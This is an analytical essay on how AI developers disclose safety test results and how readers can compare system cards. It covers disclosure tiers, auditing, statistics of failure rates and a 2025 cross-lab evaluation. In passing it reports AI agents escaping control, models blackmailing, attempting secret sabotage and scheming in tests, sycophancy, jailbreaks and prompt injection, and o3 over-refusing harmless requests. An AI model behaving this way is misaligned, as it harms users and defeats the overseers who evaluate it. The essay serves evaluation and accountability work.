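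OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It does assess the models under that framework in its cards, but the Midas Project points out that the framework does not assess loss of control, which had become the most pressing danger that summer after OpenAI's agents escaped. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately or not at all, and they could spot the omission only because OpenAI had published its promise.

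### "The details could help someone build a weapon"

The most serious reason for withholding details is that a test of dangerous knowledge may itself contain dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, makes this case in its brief on biological tests, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The brief distinguishes *information hazards*, where the published details themselves are useful to an attacker, from *attention hazards*, where publication alerts people to a possible misuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the wider problem the "transparency-security trade-off", because information that lets the public hold a company to account can also help people who would exploit it.

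Reed and colleagues answer that a company can usually remove the dangerous part. For example, it can print a question with the pathogen's name blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. For details the company can't publish, they repeat STREAM's suggestion to include a statement from an independent body. The Forum wants public reports on benchmarks to include one example question, redacted if necessary. None of the three reports in Reed and colleagues' study had one, although all three came from Forum members.

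The danger also varies widely between tests. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a scenario in which an email assistant can hide its own mistake, but might be able to reuse a successful jailbreak from a published transcript on another customer's account. Developers should therefore use this reason to withhold particular passages rather than a whole chapter. Companies seem able to make such distinctions when they want to. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding information on other indicators, but both publish satisfactory explanations of how they protect their models from theft.

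### "Published scenarios end up in training"

A developer may train on a published test by accident or on purpose, and either would make later scores meaningless.

Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single question carries much less risk than publishing the whole benchmark. They are clearly right about the risk from leaked items. Suppose Developer A has 1,000 test items from six scenario families and publishes one item from each family. If a later model trained on those six items and never failed them, its measured failure rate would fall only from 10% to about 9.94%.

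But the reply is weaker for tests of behaviour than for tests of knowledge. One virology question does not reveal the answers to the others, but someone could use one blackmail scenario as a template for thousands of similar ones, like those Kutasov and colleagues used. A developer worried about this could publish examples from a retired test and show the current items to an auditor.

Keeping test items private also doesn't stop Developer A, which holds them, from training on them. None of this justifies withholding the list of families that A has already used in training, because the list contains no test items.

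### "Our training data and methods are trade secrets"

When xAI challenged AB 2013, it argued that disclosure would give others a "roadmap" to how it develops and trains its models, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. A company that has spent heavily to find out which data works has an interest in keeping that knowledge from rivals. Wan and colleagues suggest two further motives that companies are less likely to mention publicly: developers facing copyright lawsuits have reason to say little about their data, and publishing a model's risks could expose its developer to claims from people the model harms.

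IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly all of this and stay in business, but OpenAI would probably lose more by publishing the same details. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, far less than the leading developers spend, and it sells to businesses that want to know where a model's data came from.

Anthropic is a better example for safety training. Kutasov and colleagues described the kinds of scenario they used, how they produced the responses and how well each dataset worked, which is far more than a safety report needs. Copyright is also less of a concern for safety training, since developers and their models write most of the scenarios. A rival would learn very little from a sentence such as "we trained on scenarios in which an assistant could hide a coding error".

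A company with a real secret to protect can still say that it is withholding something. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that promises to publish evaluation results while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information". The reviewers asked that the criteria for redaction be set in advance. Without such criteria, the developer can decide what is sensitive after seeing the results.

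### "There isn't time before the release"

One company declined to take part in the Transparency Index because its team was too busy to write a report. Testing may also be rushed, and the staff who could explain a result are often busy running the next test.

Some of the missing information could take weeks to produce, because developers would have to search all the training data for paraphrases of test items or build tests from new scenario families. But many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found would take minutes to fill. The number of questions and the experts' scores are often in the benchmark's original paper, and a developer that did not test other scenario families can say so in one sentence.

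The Index offers some evidence on how long fuller disclosure takes. Companies had four weeks to answer all 100 indicators, with up to two more on request, and seven did so. After the researchers sent all 13 companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or corrected an average of 19 answers each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Much of the missing information therefore already existed and only needed writing down. A company that runs out of time can publish a dated supplement later, as OpenAI did when it revised the Astra card.

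### Disclosure in tiers

If some details are too dangerous or valuable to publish, a company can give different readers different amounts. The Forum's brief proposes three tiers for biological tests:

| Tier | Who receives the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, example tasks, main findings, public benchmark results, limitations |
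| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, ways the testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | The developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private datasets |

The brief records the preliminary thinking of the companies that would have to follow it, and they disagreed on some points. Many experts wanted testers to publish how they enhanced a model, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Because there was no consensus, the brief put these details in the second tier and suggested that companies could still publish the number of hours spent.

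The brief puts training data in its most restricted tier because of concerns about misuse, commercial secrecy and unwanted attention. The entry refers to the *specific* data that made a model better at a biological benchmark, and according to a footnote, developers may want to announce that they left out certain data, such as virology data. Publishing a list of the scenario families used in safety training would not conflict with this. The brief does not cover tests of behaviour, so a developer that cited it as a reason to withhold such a list would be applying it beyond its scope.

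A company may move several items to a more restricted tier depending on the results. If a test reveals a serious weakness, the company may withhold even the model's name. Withholding details is sensible while the weakness is unfixed, but it means that the tests described most fully in public will tend to be the reassuring ones. A company can reduce this bias by publishing a list of all the tests it ran, including those whose results it withholds.

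Some of the experts behind the brief wanted companies to disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, publishing the test gives an attacker little help, and if it is false, outsiders need the details to find the mistake. The same argument applies to a claim that a model behaves well. A developer that asks people to rely on a reassuring result should disclose more about it than about an alarming one.

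### What a reader, an auditor and a regulator could check

Suppose Developer A adopts these tiers for its safety report. The auditor receives the first two tiers and the private test items, which the Forum would let evaluators see if necessary. The regulator can ask for everything.

| What Developer A states | Public reader | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaved harmfully in 10 of 1,000 runs | Can check the arithmetic and read an example | Can reread the transcripts, recount the failures and repeat the test | Can do the same, if it has the staff |
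| The testers tried hard to provoke bad behaviour | May learn only how many hours they spent | Can read their prompts and try others | Can compare A's effort with other developers' |
| No test item was in the training data | Has to trust A | Has the test items but not the training data, so has to trust A's search | Could search the data itself |
| Safety training covered six scenario families, and all the test items came from them | Can compare the list with the examples | Can confirm which families the test items belong to, but not what A trained on | Could check the list against the data |
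| A redacted passage would help attackers | Sees only A's description of it | Can confirm this if A shows the passage | Can ask for the original |

An auditor under this scheme could verify almost everything about the test conditions but very little about how they relate to the training, because that requires both the test items and the training data. The auditor could instead write the search terms and watch A's staff search the data on A's own computers. The terms could include passages certain to be in the data, such as well-known Wikipedia sentences, to check that the search works.

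How much an auditor can check also depends on what the company hands over. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access to a company's own test results. At the lowest, the company answers yes or no to questions about them, so the auditor can do little more than repeat the company's word. The next level adds details of the methods. At the highest, the auditor gets full reports and transcripts and can look for flawed methods or misleading results. A statement that "an independent auditor reviewed our evaluations" could refer to any of these levels.

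The table shows what a regulator could do with full access, but current regulators receive less. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the original for five years. If someone later opens an investigation, the investigator could therefore check whether a redaction was justified.

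*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that this is unlikely to happen routinely because the law has no systematic way of verifying compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that description. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable to the law, which it describes as a way for government to verify what companies claim. But it too concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

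The federal government's voluntary testing scheme shows how little a restricted tier may offer the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the standards were confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or even name the participants. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Readers can't conclude anything about Astra's safety from that. To be useful to outsiders, a confidential review has to end in a public statement of who did the review, what they examined, and what they concluded.

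A model that a company uses only internally may never get a system card, because it isn't released. For these models, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends regular reports, with the more sensitive details shared privately with regulators or evaluators such as METR.

### Signs of a gap

Readers can often tell from the wording that something is missing, even when they can't find out what it is.

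| In the report | What it may conceal | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate with no number of runs or scenarios | A handful of scenarios repeated many times | How many different scenarios were there, and how many runs of each? |
| A result for "the model", with no checkpoint named | A test of an earlier or safer version | Is this the version that customers use? |
| "Out of distribution" with no description of the training distribution | New items from a familiar family | Which families did safety training cover? |
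| "With safeguards", none of them named | Protection from software that some customers won't have | Which safeguards were on, and what was the rate without them? |
| A comparison only with the company's previous model | Both models may be past the danger point | How do human experts score? |
| A well-known benchmark in an unusual format | An easier test, or one that no longer separates good models from better ones | What is the score with the standard method? |
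| "We found no evidence of" a behaviour | A brief or insensitive search | How many transcripts did the testers read, and would their method have caught a planted case? |
| A risk category in the company's framework but not in its report | An assessment that is private, or that nobody did | Did the company assess it, and who has seen the result? |
| A test from the last report that is absent from the new one | A worse result, or a test that had stopped being useful | Why did the company drop it? |

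A reader should search a company's other documents before treating a gap as deliberate. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent look for information on six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant material that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. It also returned irrelevant material and missed things the humans had found, so someone still had to check its results.

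If readers can't find the information anywhere, they should consider what harm publishing it could have done. A company may have good reason to withhold the text of a biology question, but it has much less reason to withhold the number of questions or the name of the checkpoint. Its staff already know these details, and publishing them would help neither an attacker nor a rival. If such details are missing, readers should give the result less weight until the company supplies them.

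## Deciding whether two safety reports can be compared

Even two reports without gaps can describe tests that don't support a comparison. A reader who has a failure rate from each can check six things, in this order:

1. Did both tests measure the same behaviour and count it in the same way?
2. Did both models face the same items, and did the same grader score them?
3. Did the testers elicit in the same way, or did each get as much out of its model as possible?
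4. Were the safeguards in the same state?
5. Did the items stand in the same relation to each model's training?
6. Is the difference larger than the uncertainty?

This order saves work because there is little point in calculating the uncertainty of two scores that measure different behaviours. If the test conditions don't match, a reader can sometimes still compare the models by working out which one the mismatch favoured. Suppose two models are tested on the same items, and model A fails in 1% of runs without outside safeguards while model B fails in 4% with them. Switching on A's safeguards should only lower its rate, so A did better even though the conditions favoured B. If A's 1% had come with safeguards and B's 4% without them, the reader could not tell which model was better behaved.

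### The same behaviour and the same items

A test's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI merged its "harassment" test into its "hate" test and renamed its "violence" test "gore". A reader who matched categories by name across OpenAI's cards would compare two different tests under "hate" and miss that "violence" and "gore" are the same test.

The tests also have to count the behaviour in the same way. A "hallucination rate" could be the share of all questions that a model answers falsely, or the share of only those it tried to answer. In an invented test of factual questions, model A declines 70% of them and gets half of the rest wrong, while model B declines 10% and gets 40% of the rest wrong. A gives a false answer to 15% of all questions and B to 36%, so A looks more reliable. As a share of the questions they tried to answer, the figures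 are 50% and 40%, so B looks more reliable.

Comparing two models on the same test items can still be unfair if the testers chose those items because one of the models failed on them. Suppose models A and B each fail on 10% of a large pool of prompts, their failures are unrelated, and each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. If the testers keep only the prompts that A failed on, A will fail on all of them and B on about 10%.

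OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra use prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less often for that reason, so the gap between Sol and Astra on these prompts probably overstates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak in general.

### When prompts may differ

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says scoring should always be identical, but prompts and settings can vary with the purpose of the test. Testers should hold a prompt constant if they want to know how it works on different models, and look for the prompt that works best for each model if they want to know what each is capable of.

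Suppose two models score 30% and 50% on a set of weapons questions when given the same prompt, but each scores 55% with the prompt that works best for it. The first pair of scores accurately describes how the models respond to the shared prompt, but it is not evidence that the first model is less dangerous.

The Network wrote its rule mainly for capability tests, and the rule needs a restriction for behaviour tests. A developer that tunes its prompt for a weapons test makes its model look more dangerous, so it has little reason to overdo the tuning. In a behaviour test, an added instruction to respect permissions could make the model look safer than it is for customers who don't use that instruction. Testers should therefore give every model the same instructions, or give each model the instructions it ships with.

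Safety scores can be hard to compare when it's unclear whether the models had the same instructions, as in OpenAI's test of whether a model avoids overwriting users' data. For earlier system cards, OpenAI had tested and deployed its models with extra cautionary instructions, but it trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions in this comparison. If it did, the scores compare the two models roughly as customers got them. If it didn't, Sol did worse under the same instructions, despite being trained to perform well without the extra ones.

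### Safeguards and training

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A reader who compares a rival's biology score with Fable's learns about the product most customers will use, but may learn more about the underlying model by comparing the rival's score with Mythos's.

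How a test relates to training is harder to check because developers disclose so little about it. When they do disclose it, readers should compare results from the same class, such as two results on new scenario families. For example, if another developer tests its model only on unfamiliar attackers, the fair comparison is with Astra's score on the half of its jailbreak prompts that came from a held-out attacker.

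### Whether the difference exceeds the uncertainty

Suppose model A fails on 2% of 500 independent items and model B fails on 4% of another 500. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500}} \approx 0.0108,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 2-point difference, from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so it just includes zero. B failed twice as often, but the data are still compatible with two equally safe models.

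With the same two rates and about 560 items per model, the confidence interval for the difference would exclude zero. But testers who planned for only 560 would miss a true difference of this size about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, they would need about 1,140 items per model.

The calculation changes if both models answered the same items. Let $b$ be the number of items that only A failed, $c$ the number that only B failed, and $n$ the total. The standard error is then

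$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Model A fails 10 of 500 shared items, and model B fails 20. The number of items that only A failed is $b$, and the number that only B failed is $c$. If B failed all ten items that A failed, then $b = 0$ and $c = 10$, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points, which excludes zero. If the two models failed entirely different items, then $b = 10$ and $c = 20$, and the interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, which includes zero. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two failure rates alone, so testers should also publish $b$ and $c$.

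Some cards leave out even the number of items. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives scores on the gore test of 0.800 for GPT-5.5, 0.708 for Sol and 0.585 for Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, without confidence intervals. All seven scores in that row are multiples of 1/65, to three decimal places, so the test probably had 65 items. Sol's score is 9 points lower than GPT-5.5's, with a margin of error of 15 points if we treat the items as independent and ignore that both models were tested on the same ones, so the difference could easily be chance. Luna's score is about 22 points lower than GPT-5.5's with a similar margin, so its decline is probably real.

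A reader who compares many categories will also find some differences by chance. If two models are equally safe in all 20 categories, on average one difference will still fall outside its 95% interval. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 and Sol would break its rules in ordinary use and found two significant changes. Violations on sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and those on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so chance alone would produce about one significant change for every ten categories.

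An interval may also cover only the test's own items, and not the wider class of similar ones that NIST distinguishes from them.

### Two system cards from 2026

OpenAI published Astra's card about six weeks after Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5. Both cards cover harmful requests, so a customer might use them to see which model refuses such requests more reliably. OpenAI's main test of this is Production Benchmarks.

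| Check | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether the model's responses and actions comply with OpenAI's policies | Responses to harmful requests | Rough |
| Items and grader | Difficult cases based on OpenAI's production data; OpenAI's own policies and graders | Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's production data, so its items are different | No |
| Elicitation and safeguards | Safeguards outside the model off; reasoning effort missing from the description | Final version with "safeguards" unless Anthropic states otherwise | Unclear |
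| Relation to training | Missing for this test, though OpenAI discusses it for jailbreak and alignment tests | No section on overlap between training data and test items | Unknown |
| Uncertainty | Not worth calculating | Not worth calculating | – |

The customer can't rank the models by these two refusal rates, if only because the test items aren't comparable. OpenAI built its test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A low score for Astra could therefore reflect only the difficulty of the test.

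The customer would have a better chance of comparing the models on a test that both developers used. One candidate in Astra's card is a Gray Swan arena that tests models against indirect prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. If another card reports results from the same arena, the customer should check that both models faced the same version of the attacks, with the same number of attempts and the same safeguards. The customer also needs to know whether either developer had trained its model on Gray Swan's attacks.

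A shared benchmark name doesn't make two scores comparable, even within one company. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra both report Production Benchmarks, and OpenAI switched off the safeguards outside the model for both. But OpenAI describes the measure as a check on the model's output in the GPT-5.6 card, and as a check on responses and actions in Astra's. Astra's card is therefore the better source for comparing Sol with Astra, because OpenAI reports both scores there side by side. Even there, "Sol" may be a later version than the one OpenAI launched.

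### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI had come closer to a direct comparison in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that the tests could run.

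*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 also scored the transcripts, in nearly all cases without being told which model had produced them.

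On most of these measures, o3 did about as well as the best Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. But o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean nothing, because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. They believe clear differences between models are generally real. However, the ranking partly depended on the auditor. When Sonnet 4 chose its own lines of questioning in a separate set of 50 investigations per model, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

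Anthropic's harness also suited its own models better, because the company had built it for Claude and it passed tool calls as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated mechanism for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts, most often by claiming to use a tool and then ending the turn without calling it. Bowman and colleagues doubt that this changed the results on misuse or sycophancy much, but it made the more complicated tool-use tests hard to interpret.

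A poor test set-up can make a model look safer than it is. In a test of secret sabotage, Anthropic used each company's own tool mechanism but did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than the others, which would make them look more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how capable each model was under these conditions. To separate sabotage skill from general capability, they also scored the harmless main task that each model had to do at the same time. If a model also does badly on the main task, its low sabotage score is weak evidence that it is safe.

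The blackmail scenario in "Agentic Misalignment" had to be modified before it could be run on o3 and o4-mini, which blackmailed in 9% and 1% of samples. Because of the changes, the paper advises against comparing these rates with those of the other models.

OpenAI (2025) gave models 60 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, each in about 20 variations. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader tended to make mistakes when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing, and this happened more often with Claude.

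Scoring two models the same way can still be unfair. Suppose models A and B both comply with 2% of harmful requests, and the grader catches every case but also mistakes 1% of A's refusals and 4% of B's for compliance. It will report about 3% for A and 6% for B. The testers have followed the Network's rule on scoring, but B looks twice as harmful as A although the two are equally safe. Testers should check the grader's decisions against human judgments separately for each model.

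Two models' safety scores may not be comparable if the test was built from attacks on only one of them. To test whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user pressures it not to, OpenAI replayed conversations from its human testers' attacks on particular models. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks targeted its own models, and it points out that Claude may have weaknesses the test didn't look for.

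Anthropic and OpenAI tested Claude under different conditions. Anthropic switched off Claude's extended reasoning in its main audit, while OpenAI left it on in most tests. The setting matters because Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's scheming tests with reasoning than without it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed to have produced a precise ranking. The most reliable findings appear in both companies' evaluations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily in Anthropic's audit and were easier to jailbreak in OpenAI's tests. The two companies used different items and graders, so a fault in one company's method is unlikely to explain the result.

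### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network's members have also run tests together, mainly to agree on methods. One exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Members divided the work by subject, and the EU's AI Office was one of three that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

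These exercises have exposed disagreements about what counts as a failure. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up the third exercise with a joint test of whether agents leak data in routine use, with no attacker involved. They report that agents in the earlier exercise had struggled even with harmless handling of sensitive data. An agent could fail because it misunderstood how sensitive the data was or who would see it. The institutes also warn that automated and human graders may reach inconsistent results because opinions differ about a task and its context.

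Graders may disagree about whether an agent has leaked data if it sends one employee's home address to another who is organising a delivery. A better automated grader would not settle such differences. Institutes that want comparable counts would have to agree on many cases like this before testing, and publish them with the scoring guide.

### NIST's tests on blind data

NIST launched a programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, or AITE, on 27 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST (2026) describes how it works:

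1. An organisation with unpublished data submits a dataset and a task.
2. A developer volunteers a model.
3. NIST runs the model on data that the developer has never seen, and scores every model with the same metric.
4. NIST publishes the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty.

This would settle the questions of items and scoring, and should keep test items out of the training data. But readers can't yet use AITE to compare models' safety. NIST's *FAQs* lists the initial subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. The programme also started with results from only one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets or fields, but gives no dates for the later phases.

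NIST warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks. Keeping test items secret also doesn't stop a developer from practising on similar ones, as with Scale AI's chemistry benchmark. If NIST extended the programme to safety behaviour, it would need to ask developers which families of items they had trained on, or keep the families secret too.

### Whether readers can adjust for differences

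On one view, developers need only disclose their training and test conditions in a standard form, because readers can adjust for any differences. Disclosure takes little effort, and it leaves each developer free to test the dangers of its own products. It can also correct a misleading headline result. In another invented example, Developer D runs 800 easy scenarios and 200 hard ones, while Developer E runs 200 easy and 800 hard.

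| | Easy scenarios | Hard scenarios | Headline failure rate | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer D | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Developer E | 0.5% | 8% | 6.5% | 4.25% |

E's model did better on both kinds of scenario, but its overall rate is more than twice as high because it was tested on more of the hard kind. A reader who has the separate rates can weight both kinds equally, which reverses the ranking.

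The comparison works only if both developers mean the same thing by "hard". The reader also needs to know how much each important difference changes the scores, and this is usually unknown for a different grader or harness. In 3GPP's experiment with a shared decoder, mobile-phone companies generated test data from the same written assumptions and still got widely different scores.

OpenAI's practice is further evidence against relying on adjustment. It wanted to check its published forecasts of how GPT-5.5 would behave in use against what happened, but it had changed its forecasting method so much that it considered a fair check infeasible. It presumably had far better records of both methods than any outside reader will have of two rival companies' tests. To compare GPT-5.5 with Sol, it ran the same simulation for both models instead of trying to correct for differences in method.

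With standard disclosure, a reader could often see that two results are not comparable, and sometimes which model the mismatch favours. The reader could rarely work out what the scores would have been under the same conditions.

### Whether only common tests will do

Others would conclude that only common tests run by third parties can make models comparable. An outside tester can use the same items and grader for every model, and has less reason to favour any company. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic supports this view. Many of its problems arose because each company used tests built around its own models. OpenAI sees particular value in independent evaluators, such as the British and American government institutes, for standardising the software behind such tests.

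Some outside testers already have suitable tests. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, lists three, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which several developers have used in their own reports. The SecureBio report gives results for Sol and for a version of Sol without refusals. If SecureBio ran the same tests on rival models, with good elicitation for each, readers could compare the models' dangerous knowledge without relying on each developer's scoring.

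But shared tests don't replace disclosure. SecureBio had several checkpoints of Sol and reported on one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so it relied on OpenAI to tell it what it was testing. The models also still differ in how they were trained, and a single harness may suit some models better than others, whoever runs it.

Common tests are also slow to cover new dangers. OpenAI reported results on its shortcut test less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and several governments would probably have needed longer to agree on a common test. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because these take so much organising. As a middle course, they suggest that developers publish their test materials, which they think could reach more people. Other developers and outside testers can then run the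 same test, but developers can also train on it.

The evidence supports using shared tests to rank models from different companies. A developer can often compare two of its own models well enough by running both through the same test, as OpenAI did with Sol and Astra.

### Whether it is too early for a template

A third group of arguments is against fixing any template yet. Bowman and colleagues describe the science of alignment evaluations as new and far from mature, and tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI dropped two prompt-injection tests from Astra's card because nearly all recent models scored close to the maximum on them. A template that required those tests would have made developers keep reporting results that no longer distinguished good models from better ones. A standard form could also make figures look comparable when they are not, as happened with California's disengagement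 reports.

These are good reasons not to standardize the tests, but much weaker reasons not to standardize what developers disclose about them. A disclosure template could cover the model version, the safeguards, the number of attempts, the grader's errors and the scenario families used in training. These items would have applied equally well to the tests OpenAI dropped and the ones it kept. To reduce false comparisons, the template could also require developers to name the earlier or rival results they consider comparable and explain why.

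Developers who replace a test can keep some comparison with past results by running the old and new tests together for one release, or by running older models on the new test. A test can also remain useful when scores are near the maximum. On OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, which means the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate. With enough runs, testers can measure differences of that size.

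No developer has yet tried a common template for tests of behaviour, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would mislead readers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also leaves such tests out of its best practice. Both points are reasons for governments to wait before prescribing particular tests of behaviour, but they don't justify leaving out the model version or the state of the safeguards, which developers can already report for any test.
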